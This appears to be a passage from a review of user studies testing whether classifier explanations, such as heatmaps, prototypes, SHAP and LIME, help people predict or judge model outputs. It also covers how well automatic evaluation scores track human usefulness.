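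A more direct test is to tell people what the classifier detects. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) did this with the same three experiments. Its method cuts many pictures with the same label into smaller crops and searches for patterns of activity inside the network, called concepts, that recur across the crops. It illustrates each concept with the crops in which the pattern is strongest and makes a separate heatmap for each one.

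In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marked part of the picture but did little to explain the mistake. The new method identified dirt and ski trousers as the concepts that had contributed most to the label. Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski trousers to clear snow. The classifier had apparently matched the astronaut's suit to the trousers.

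The table compares the results in the third session. The figures without explanations are those from the 2021 study.

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Pictures of the concepts | 85.1% | 89.4% | 53.3% |
| Pictures and a heatmap for each concept | 95.5% | 85.5% | 49.4% |

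People scored close to perfect on huskies and wolves when they had information about both "what" and "where". They also did well on leaves, though the differences between methods on that task are small given groups of about 30 people. They did no better than chance on foxes.

The "where, not what" account was meant to explain the foxes, so adding "what" should have helped most there. Perhaps the method did not give people the right information. A crop of a fox's ear shows that the ear matters, but people still have to guess which property of it matters. The classifier's confusion may also have followed no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples. Even without explanations, people never got much above 60%. The results therefore support the view that heatmaps leave out useful information, but not the claim that this is why they failed on the foxes.

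Another way to show people what a classifier responds to is to show them similar pictures. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (*Won't You See My Neighbor?*, 2022) asked 149 crowd workers to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as related to baseball. One group also saw the four pictures most similar to it according to the network's internal features. In the last of three rounds, this group predicted 14.3 of 20 outputs correctly, compared with 12.8 for the group without the extra pictures.

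The difference is statistically clear, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures, so someone who could recognise baseball and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14. The extra pictures may have helped mainly by discouraging people from predicting errors on pictures the classifier got right. They also made participants in this group less accurate when labelling the pictures themselves, with 98.9% correct before they saw similar pictures and about 93% afterwards.

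### Features that have no location

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that brightness, contrast and overall colour can affect a classifier's output, but a heatmap cannot mark them as such because they are not in any particular place in the picture. A heatmap also cannot mark something that is missing. When a classifier failed to find a cat, the heatmap for "cat" was usually almost empty, so it did not show what the classifier would have needed to find one.

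One study tested 64 people with a technical background on a network that detects objects in photographs. For each of 14 new pictures, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's outputs and predicted whether the network would find a cat or a horse. The half who saw heatmaps on the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others (*p* = 0.045). A 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from almost zero to about 11 percentage points.

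Comparing both scores with 50% makes them look better than they should. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, including four in which there was none, so always answering "yes" would have scored 71%. Always giving the true answer would have scored only 43%, because the network was wrong on eight pictures. Participants seem to have leaned towards the true answer. They predicted that the network would be right 67% of the time. Their predictions were correct for 79% of the pictures where it correctly found the animal, but for only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses.

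Heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. The researchers separated features with a location, such as ears or legs, from general properties, such as colour, background or image quality. Features with a location made up 84% of the answers from people who saw heatmaps and 55% of the answers from people who didn't. The heatmaps may have taught people what the network responds to, or they may have drawn attention away from general properties that also mattered. Both may have happened to some extent, which would be consistent with the small gain in accuracy.

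### A heatmap designed to give the answer

If heatmaps fail because they are inaccurate or incomplete, an ideal heatmap should succeed. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, using maps they drew by rule and called oracle explanations. They gave 43 people with some machine learning experience two tasks involving networks that detect buses and trains.

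In the first task, participants saw a picture and chose which of two models was more likely to label it correctly. One model had learned from wrongly labelled data and actually detected cars, vans and lorries. In the second task, a form of counterfactual prediction, participants knew the output for a picture and predicted whether blurring a large part of the picture would change that output. Some groups saw heatmaps only during practice, and others saw them during the test too.

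| Heatmap | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With about six people in each group, most intervals extend 9 to 12 points on either side, so the study could have missed all but very large gains. SmoothGrad produced both the highest and the lowest score in the first task, which suggests that much of the variation was due to chance.

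The oracle group in the first task could see both models' maps during the test, and the difference between the maps always indicated the better model. Anyone who had worked out this rule could have answered every question correctly, but the group was right only 75.6% of the time. People need to learn how to read a heatmap, and 32 practice examples were not enough for most of them.

Heatmaps may also have distracted people from simple patterns. In the blur task, blurring never changed the model's output if the model had found no bus or train in the original picture. Five of the six people without heatmaps mentioned this when they described the model, but only three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. Some of the others proposed complicated theories, such as that the model had trouble with vehicles at certain angles. In the first task, however, people with oracle maps were the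 most likely to notice that one model mistook cars for buses and trains, though this did not significantly improve their choices.

### Image studies of 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers on heatmaps include user studies, but many of these don't measure prediction. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heatmap and a partly hidden picture and had to name the object. Like Peek-a-boom, this tests whether a heatmap marks recognisable parts. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used pictures that contained at least two objects and heatmaps made from a text prompt. The 200 participants did not know the prompt and had to work out which object the heatmap was for. A heatmap can do well on this test by covering the right object, even if people learn nothing that would help them predict the model's output on another picture.

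In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a classifier's decision and whether they trusted its output. They made no predictions, so the study does not directly test whether the heatmaps improved their understanding.

*VITAL* (2025) asked people to predict how covering part of a picture would affect a unit inside a network. But it continued the work of Zimmermann and colleagues, using synthetic images of what the unit responds to instead of heatmaps. The closest recent study of forward prediction with heatmaps is by Baer and colleagues, who used line charts instead of photographs. Even when the heatmap highlighted exactly the right part of the line, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.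 Such errors are harder to detect with photographs, because people can often guess well from what they recognise.

### When heatmaps have helped

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for image models. Of the 47 that included a comparison without explanations, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. These percentages add up to more than 100% because many studies had mixed results, and they do not reflect the size of the effects. None of the studies in which people predicted a model's outputs found a benefit under every condition it tested.

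Heatmaps helped most consistently when people had to find a bias, as with the huskies and wolves. They suit this task because people mainly need to learn that the classifier relies on an unexpected part of the picture. They were less useful for other faults. In one study that Müller describes, heatmaps helped people judge a model that relied on a misleading pattern in its data, but not one that had learned from wrong labels or had some of its internal numbers reset.

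Even a bias can be hard to see in a heatmap. In an experiment for *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowd workers used heatmaps to judge whether a classifier relied more on the content of a picture or on a caption within it. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study used two heatmap methods, and whenever one conveyed the right answer, the other conveyed the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. In this task, the workers had to compare the importance of two marked areas, while the husky maps only had to draw attention to the background.

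Heatmaps have also helped when the important features were easy to tell apart but hard to find, as with the leaves. Müller found similar results in studies where people learned to classify pictures themselves. Seeing heatmaps during training made them more accurate on later pictures shown without maps. In these studies, as in Colin and colleagues' experiments, people saw several examples of the same categories and could look for what the marked areas had in common. Shen and Huang's workers, by contrast, had to interpret the maps for each error separately.

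Practice does not make heatmaps useful if people can learn the same thing more easily in another way. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers had 50 examples of a single question, but they learned a good deal about the model from feedback alone, and heatmaps added no measurable benefit. A heatmap is most likely to help people who would otherwise look in the wrong place but can recognise what matters when they look in the right one.

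## Why do some explanations look helpful when they are not?

People can find an explanation convincing when the model is wrong, and they can feel that they understand a model whose outputs they cannot predict. This happens partly because explanations often look much the same for right and wrong outputs, and partly because of how people judge reasons and their own knowledge.

### Accepting one output or choosing among four

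Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers. One kind was Grad-CAM heatmaps for an ordinary network. The other three came from classifiers designed to be interpretable:

- **BagNet** scores small patches of a picture for each label, adds up the scores and picks the label with the highest total. A heatmap of the patch scores shows how it reached its output.
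- **ProtoPNet** is the classifier by Chen and colleagues that compares parts of a picture with prototypes of each class.
- **ProtoTree** is a decision tree that checks at each step whether a particular prototype is present in the picture.

Kim and colleagues tested all four methods on photographs of 200 bird species, and also tested Grad-CAM and BagNet on ImageNet photographs. They hid the label names in nearly all the studies so that people had to rely on the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

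In the first task, participants saw one of the classifier's outputs at a time, with its explanation, and said whether they thought the output was right. The classifier was right on five of the ten pictures.

| Explanation | Pictures | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
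| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, people accepted 71% of the correct outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM on bird images, the gap was only about five percentage points, so a heatmap for a mistake was almost as persuasive as one for a correct label.

In the second task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels side by side and picked the label they thought was correct. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, the options were the classifier's four highest-scoring labels if it was right, or its three highest-scoring labels and the correct one if it was wrong. Participants in these studies also picked the label they thought the classifier had given, which is forward prediction with the explanations shown. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

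| Explanation | Pictures | Found the correct label: classifier right | Found the correct label: classifier wrong | Found the classifier's output: classifier right | Found the classifier's output: classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | Birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 54.5% | – | – | – |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 33.8% | – | – | – |
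| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

When the classifier was right, its output and the correct label were the same, and people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds identified that label about 70% of the time. When it was wrong, they identified its output 53.6% of the time but the correct label only 26.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The heatmaps therefore gave people some idea of what the classifier would output, but little help in noticing that it was wrong.

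### Confirmation bias

Kim and colleagues say people often accepted wrong outputs because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. Someone who sees an output with a heatmap may look for a reason why the marked region makes sense, and can usually think of one. Finding a reason for each label is harder with four explanations side by side, because at most one of the labels can be correct.

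Giving people more evidence helped only a little. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, some groups also saw three example pictures of the label the classifier had chosen. In the bird task with Grad-CAM explanations, people who saw the examples accepted 83.2% of correct outputs, about 11 points more than the group without them. They still accepted 63.2% of wrong outputs, four points fewer than the other group.

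These results show that people could not reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones. They are weaker evidence that explanations made people more credulous, because no group judged outputs without explanations. Kim and colleagues left this group out because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no relevant information. But that group would have shown how often people accept an output by default. People who expect classifiers to be right most of the time might accept 60% or 70% of outputs without any explanation. If so, the heatmaps failed to correct a belief people already held.

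### Explanations that look alike

Grad-CAM heatmaps tend to mark the same thing whether the classifier's output is right or wrong. The strongest point of the heatmap for the classifier's output was on the bird in 92% of the bird pictures it got right and 83% of those it got wrong. In the pictures it got wrong, the heatmap for the correct label had its strongest point on the bird 73% of the time. A person who picked the heatmap that marked the bird most clearly would therefore tend to choose the classifier's wrong label over the correct one. This may be why people identified the classifier's output more easily than the correct label.

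Kim and colleagues may have made the first task harder by rescaling each heatmap separately, which could make weak evidence for a label look like strong evidence. In the four-way task they used a common scale, so differences in strength stayed visible.

BagNet's heatmaps were accurate by design, but people still had trouble using them to predict its output. They only had to pick the heatmap with the most red and the least blue, because BagNet chooses the label with the highest total. On birds, they did this correctly 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The differences between the heatmaps were apparently too small for people to see.

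Explanations may also fail to reveal errors for a more basic reason. When a classifier chooses the wrong label, it has found more evidence for that label than for the right one, and an accurate explanation will show that evidence. If the bank's classifier wrongly refuses an applicant because it gives too much weight to her debts, the explanation will show her debts counting heavily against her, just as it would for an applicant who could not repay. A loan officer can spot the mistake only if she knows how much debts should matter.

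Kim and colleagues' participants knew little about birds and could not see the species names, so they could not draw on knowledge of the species. Bird experts might have done better, and Kim and colleagues say that an ideal study would include them. But when people in the ImageNet studies also saw the correct name of what was in the picture, most of their scores fell by one to four points. Kim and colleagues suggest that the names may have led people to prefer heatmaps that neatly covered the named object, whether or not those heatmaps belonged to the right label.

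### Two meanings of "similar"

Explanations based on prototypes seem easy to follow because people also recognise things by their resemblance to familiar examples, but a classifier may measure resemblance differently.

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the picture. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the classifier's own similarity scores. Participants probably understood how decision trees work, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the practice questions about a simple tree for classifying fruit. They could follow the steps of the explanation but did not see the resemblances the steps depended on.

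People rated the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes at an average of 2.9 out of 4 when they accepted the output and 2.0 when they rejected it. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood how the classifier decides. But confirmation bias could produce the same pattern if people first decided that the output was right and then saw more resemblance.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that *HIVE* was a poor test of these models. Participants saw the prototypes for one label at a time, without similarity scores, but many such classifiers decide by scoring a picture's similarity to the prototypes of all labels. People may also mean different things by the same rating. Kim and colleagues limited what participants saw because nobody could review explanations for 200 species, and visible scores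 would have influenced people's own ratings. The objections make the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results less certain, but they don't affect the results for heatmaps.

Davoodi and colleagues instead had people choose the better of two prototypes. This avoids the problem with rating scales, but it still measures which explanation people prefer, and they can prefer a prototype that doesn't help anyone predict the classifier's output.

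### Overestimated understanding

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well they understood the classifier, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after people saw their scores. One participant wrote, "I thought I had a good idea of the model", after scoring little better than chance.

Ratings fell by an average of about 0.4 points in the 11 studies that used the task with one output at a time, and by about 0.1 in the eight that used the four-way choice. Perhaps a yes-or-no question feels easy, so a score near 50% is more surprising.

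Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower once they had tried to explain how the devices worked. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same effect in people who read explanations of a classifier.

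The classifier estimated the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment, using a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The explanations came from SHAP, which gives each feature a weight, as LIME does, but makes the weights add up exactly to the difference between an applicant's estimated risk and the average. The average risk was 32%, and having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's estimate by seven percentage points. Participants could look through tables of 16 loans with these weights marked in colour, call up new loans and try out made-up applicants.

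Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. The online group gave its first rating before seeing any explanations.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing outputs only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the classifier works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
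| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations significantly raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding. But people did poorly on the test. Six of its eight questions asked which of five ranges contained the classifier's risk estimate for an applicant, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. The supervised group got 2.85 questions right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

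Taking the test did not lower anyone's average rating, even though most answers were wrong. People apparently cannot tell from making predictions whether those predictions are any good. Researchers will therefore learn much less by asking participants how a prediction test went than by marking the answers.

A fall in ratings after a bad score could partly reflect disappointment. The supervised group's earlier fall is better evidence of an illusion, because these people lowered their ratings after writing an explanation but before anyone had marked their work. The online group's ratings hardly changed at that stage. Its members spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten for the supervised group, and Chromik and colleagues think the online participants didn't put in enough effort to notice the gaps in their knowledge.

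The ratings may also have been less mistaken than the test scores suggest. Chromik and colleagues told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others, and only a 7 included understanding how the features interact. Someone could honestly give a 4 and still be unable to place an applicant's risk within a range of 20 percentage points.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how the illusion arises. People turned individual explanations into general rules that were easy to remember. Some concluded, for instance, that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. SHAP makes this mistake easy because it reduces a complicated calculation to one number per feature. That number may be right for one applicant, but the same feature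 can affect the next applicant differently, depending on the rest of the application.

Schuff and colleagues also tested two versions of the restaurant-review classifier described earlier, with random noise added to the score of each word. People predicted these versions significantly less accurately than the original but did not rate them as less predictable.

In a separate study by Schuff and colleagues, 200 people rated a made-up classifier that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. Their ratings did depend on how many examples they had seen and how consistent the outputs were. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people can tell for themselves whether a restaurant review is positive and mistake this for knowledge of the classifier, whereas they can't tell on their own which class a coloured shape belongs to.

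### A popular explanation that lowered accuracy

In a study of programs that detect machine-written text, the explanations that people rated most useful were also the ones with which they predicted the programs' decisions least accurately. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, recruited 36 students with a background in computer science and gave each of them one of three detectors and one kind of explanation. The detectors classified short texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT.

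As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, people in the study made predictions for the same texts before and after seeing the explanations. Schoenegger and colleagues paired each test text with a studied text that had a similar explanation, so that people had a chance to apply what they had learned.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it helped them understand why the detector made its decision and whether it would help them predict what the detector would decide.

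| Explanation | Correct before explanations | Correct after explanations | "I understand why" | "Will help me predict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 | 3.31 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 | 2.84 |

LIME had the highest ratings on both questions but the lowest accuracy afterwards. It was also the only method with a significant change in accuracy, a fall of almost ten percentage points (*p* = 0.006), which practice between the rounds cannot explain. Schoenegger and colleagues report this as a fall of 13%, which is relative to the starting score.

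The evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. Only 12 people saw LIME, and the test treats their 216 pairs of answers as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. Accuracy fell with all three detectors, but none of these falls was significant on its own. No participant compared the methods directly, so the difference in ratings is between separate groups of 12 people.

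Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the length of the explanations may have contributed. LIME showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP scored every word. A short list is easier to read and may seem clearer, but it leaves out most of what the detector responded to. There was also little agreement between five LIME explanations of the same text, so people may have learned patterns that were partly random.

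LIME may also have led people to abandon a strategy that worked. Two of the detectors were right more than 90% of the time, and the test texts were balanced between the two labels but not between right and wrong outputs. Participants could therefore score quite well by judging for themselves whether ChatGPT had written a text. Someone who instead looked for words from LIME's lists could easily do worse.

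People's ratings of explanations have not matched their test results in other studies either. Hase and Bansal's participants also gave LIME the highest ratings, but it did not clearly improve their test results on film reviews. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found a description of how the whole algorithm worked easier to understand than explanations like SHAP's, but did better on tests of understanding with the SHAP-like explanations. Röber and colleagues note that explanations of the form "with an income of £45,000, you would have been accepted" consistently raise people's ratings of their understanding, but several studies have not confirmed that they improve test results.

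Newer studies still rely on ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding text written by a language model to visual explanations significantly raised people's ratings of how well they understood an AI system's decisions and how much they trusted it. Higher trust was associated with higher perceived understanding. If people overestimate their understanding, such text could lead them to trust a system more than they should.

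### What ratings are good for

Ratings still measure things that designers need to know. People are unlikely to use an explanation they find confusing or tedious, even if it would help them predict the model. In *Tell Me a Story!* (2023), researchers turned SHAP's weights into short written accounts and asked people what they thought of them. About 92% of those who were not data scientists found the accounts easy to interpret, and a similar share considered them a valuable addition they would likely use. Some complained that the accounts covered too few features. Designers can act on that complaint, and a prediction test would not have produced it.

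Schuff and colleagues make a similar argument with an example from teaching. Students in classes built around active exercises learned more than students in lectures but felt that they had learned less, and this feeling could discourage them from using the better method. Test scores alone would not have revealed this problem. People could likewise reject an explanation that improves their predictions but leaves them feeling confused.

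Willingness to use a tool is not evidence that it works. At the end of each *HIVE* study, after seeing their scores, participants said how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. The average was 6.2 percentage points for identifying birds, 8.2 for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. People required the largest gain in accuracy to give up explanations where mistakes are most dangerous, even though the explanations they had just used had done little to help them find mistakes.

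How far a rating can be trusted depends on what people are rating. They can report whether a text was easy to read or whether they would use it again, because they are describing their own experience. But rating whether an explanation will help them predict a detector's output is a forecast, and Schoenegger and colleagues' participants got that forecast wrong.

Feedback could make people's ratings of their own understanding more realistic. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the supervised participants and 69% of the online ones agreed that the procedure, including the test and its results, had helped them judge how well they understood. Chromik and colleagues suggest building a similar exercise into the introduction to a new system, so that users find out early what they misunderstand about it.

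## Do automatic scores show which explanations help people?

Automatic scores can identify explanations that are almost useless, but they have been a poor guide to which of several reasonable explanations will help people most. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of heatmap methods, describes two main kinds of score. One measures how the classifier's output changes after removing or restoring the pixels the heatmap highlights. The other compares the heatmap with an area marked by a person.

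### How the scores work

Deletion measures how quickly the score for a label falls as a program removes pixels, starting with those the heatmap rates most important. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "beagle". For each of two heatmaps, the program blacks out a quarter of the pixels at a time, following that heatmap's ranking.

| Pixels removed | Score with heatmap A | Score with heatmap B |
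|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Deletion (area under the curve)** | **0.25** | **0.59** |

Lower is better, so heatmap A has the better score. A related score, Insertion, starts with a blurred picture and puts the pixels back, most important first. For Insertion, a larger area is better.

Deletion rests on the assumption that the score falls because the classifier has lost evidence it was using. But the score may fall only because a photograph full of black patches is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. One remedy is to retrain the classifier after each removal, which takes far more computing. Another problem, mentioned by Colin and colleagues, is that Deletion favours explanation methods that blank out pixels in the same way.

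The second kind of score needs a box that someone has drawn around the beagle. In the pointing game, a heatmap counts as a hit if its hottest pixel lies inside the box, and a method's score is the share of its heatmaps that are hits. An energy-based version measures the share of the heatmap's total intensity that falls inside the box.

Intersection over union measures overlap. A program keeps only the part of the heatmap above some threshold and calculates

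overlap score = area in both the box and the heatmap / area in either

If the box covers 10,000 pixels, the heatmap covers 8,000 and they share 6,000, then together they cover 12,000 pixels and the score is 6,000 / 12,000, or 0.5. A stricter variant, weakly supervised localisation, draws a new box around the marked area and counts a success if the two boxes overlap by more than 0.5.

All the box scores assume that the classifier identifies an object from the object's own pixels. The husky classifier relied on the snow instead, so an accurate heatmap for it would miss the box and score badly. Box scores measure whether a heatmap matches a person's judgement of where the object is, and a heatmap can score well without being faithful to the classifier.

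### Heatmaps, similar pictures and dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, compared box scores with how well people judged a classifier's labels. They analysed answers from 320 lay people and 11 machine-learning researchers. Participants saw a photograph with the label and confidence given by ResNet-34, an ImageNet classifier, and said whether the label was right. They already knew the classifier's output, so they did not have to predict it. Someone who can recognise a lorikeet can reject a wrong label without knowing anything about the classifier.

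One group of lay people saw only this information. The others also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the label's score as high as possible
- a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, from a program that ignores the classifier
- the three training pictures with the same label that were most similar to the photograph, according to the classifier's internal features

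The table shows the lay people's average accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on a harder set with 120 breeds of dog.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with similar pictures than with Grad-CAM or the maps of eye-catching objects. On dogs, people were significantly less accurate with either similar pictures or extremal perturbation than with confidence alone. The similar pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one, and lay people could not tell the two apart.

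These averages depend heavily on the choice of pictures. The classifier was right on only a third of them. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were adversarial images, whose pixels had been changed slightly to make the classifier fail. Someone who always answered "no" would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any group achieved on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs alone, weighting correctly and wrongly labelled ones by how often each occurs. By this estimate, people shown similar pictures did best on dogs, with 82.9% correct, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepted every label above a set confidence level.

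The researchers who took part also did better with similar pictures (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%), though one group had only six people and the other five. Heatmaps also usually did worse than other kinds of explanation in Müller's review. Deletion and the box scores cannot measure this advantage because they depend on a heatmap's hottest pixels, so they cannot be applied to a set of similar photographs.

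### Correlations for single pictures

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better on pictures whose heatmaps had good box scores. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. At the highest correlation, 0.22, the box score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures.

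The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. On average, only about two people judged each picture with each aid, so a picture's "human accuracy" was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. Such noise weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Here reliability is the share of the variation in measured accuracy that reflects real differences between pictures. If true accuracy averages 80% across pictures, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two judgements per picture give a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of 0.35 between the score and accuracy would then appear as 0.22, although the score would be a weak guide even at 0.35.

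The analysis also used only pictures the classifier had labelled correctly, because the boxes marked the correct object. The right answer for them was therefore always "yes". The correlations show whether people accept correct labels more often when the heatmap covers the object, but not whether a good box score helps them catch mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test Deletion.

Kim and colleagues found much the same with Grad-CAM in *HIVE*. They scored its heatmaps with the pointing game, its energy-based version and intersection over union. When participants judged one output at a time, these scores barely correlated with their confidence in it. When participants chose among four labels, the scores had no meaningful relationship with their choices. This fits the earlier finding that Grad-CAM's hottest point was usually on the bird even when the label was wrong.

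### Comparing whole methods

A designer choosing between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad needs to know whether the method with the better average score also helps people more. Colin and colleagues compared Deletion scores with utility, their measure of how much heatmaps improve people's predictions, for six methods in each of their three experiments. They found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods that helped people least with the huskies and the leaves had among the best Deletion scores.

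This is too little data to establish that more faithful heatmaps are less useful. With six methods, a correlation within one experiment would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant. In the fox experiment no method helped, so there was no real difference in usefulness for a score to predict. The heatmaps also differed in complexity, which Colin and colleagues estimated from how far JPEG, a standard image format, could compress them. In one of the two experiments where heatmaps helped, the simplest ones were the most useful, so a faithful method could have done badly because its heatmaps were hard to read.

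*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency-map methods on ImageNet with 166 technology graduates. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three photographs of one class with their heatmaps. They estimated how often the classifier was right on that class, then predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. One method was Guided Backpropagation, which uses only positive gradients and mostly marks edges.

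| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Intensity inside the box | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong guesses about photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.127 | 39% | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.069 | 44% | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 0.128 | 41% | 21.3 points | 40% |

Guided Backpropagation had the best result on four of seven automatic scores, including the two in the table. But people estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with Guided Backpropagation or LIME. On single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not significantly better than Guided Backpropagation. The differences are small, and the study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether any of the methods helped.

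Kares and colleagues also looked within each group for links between the scores and the errors in people's estimates. Better Deletion scores went with better estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, and more intensity inside the box went with better estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Of the 21 links they tested, 12 were significant, but 7 of those were the opposite of what they expected. For example, better Insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME.

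Each of these tests compared only 12 classes and did not account for some classes being harder to judge than others. A few unusual classes could therefore have produced significant results in either direction. The finding that Deletion and the energy-based pointing game are the most promising scores needs testing on many more classes.

### Scores for counterfactual explanations

Like heatmaps, explanations that describe how an input would have to change to get another label can be scored automatically. One common score is sparsity, the number of features that change. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income and smaller debts, the sparsity is 2. Researchers usually prefer a lower number because they assume people find short explanations easier to use.

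In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared sparsity and six other automatic scores with ratings from 167 people. Participants rated 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on qualities such as plausibility and detail. Across all the explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating (0.31). It measures how much closer the changed input is to typical cases of its new class than to cases of any other class. Within individual datasets, several other scores correlated moderately or strongly with ratings, but these correlations were mostly negative for mushrooms and mostly positive for obesity.

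Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven scores, using several kinds of statistical model. On average, each kind predicted the ratings of new explanations worse than guessing the average rating would. But each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, which is very few for fitting a model with up to seven inputs. With so few, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

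The study also measured opinions instead of predictions, so a score could disagree with the ratings and still identify explanations that help.
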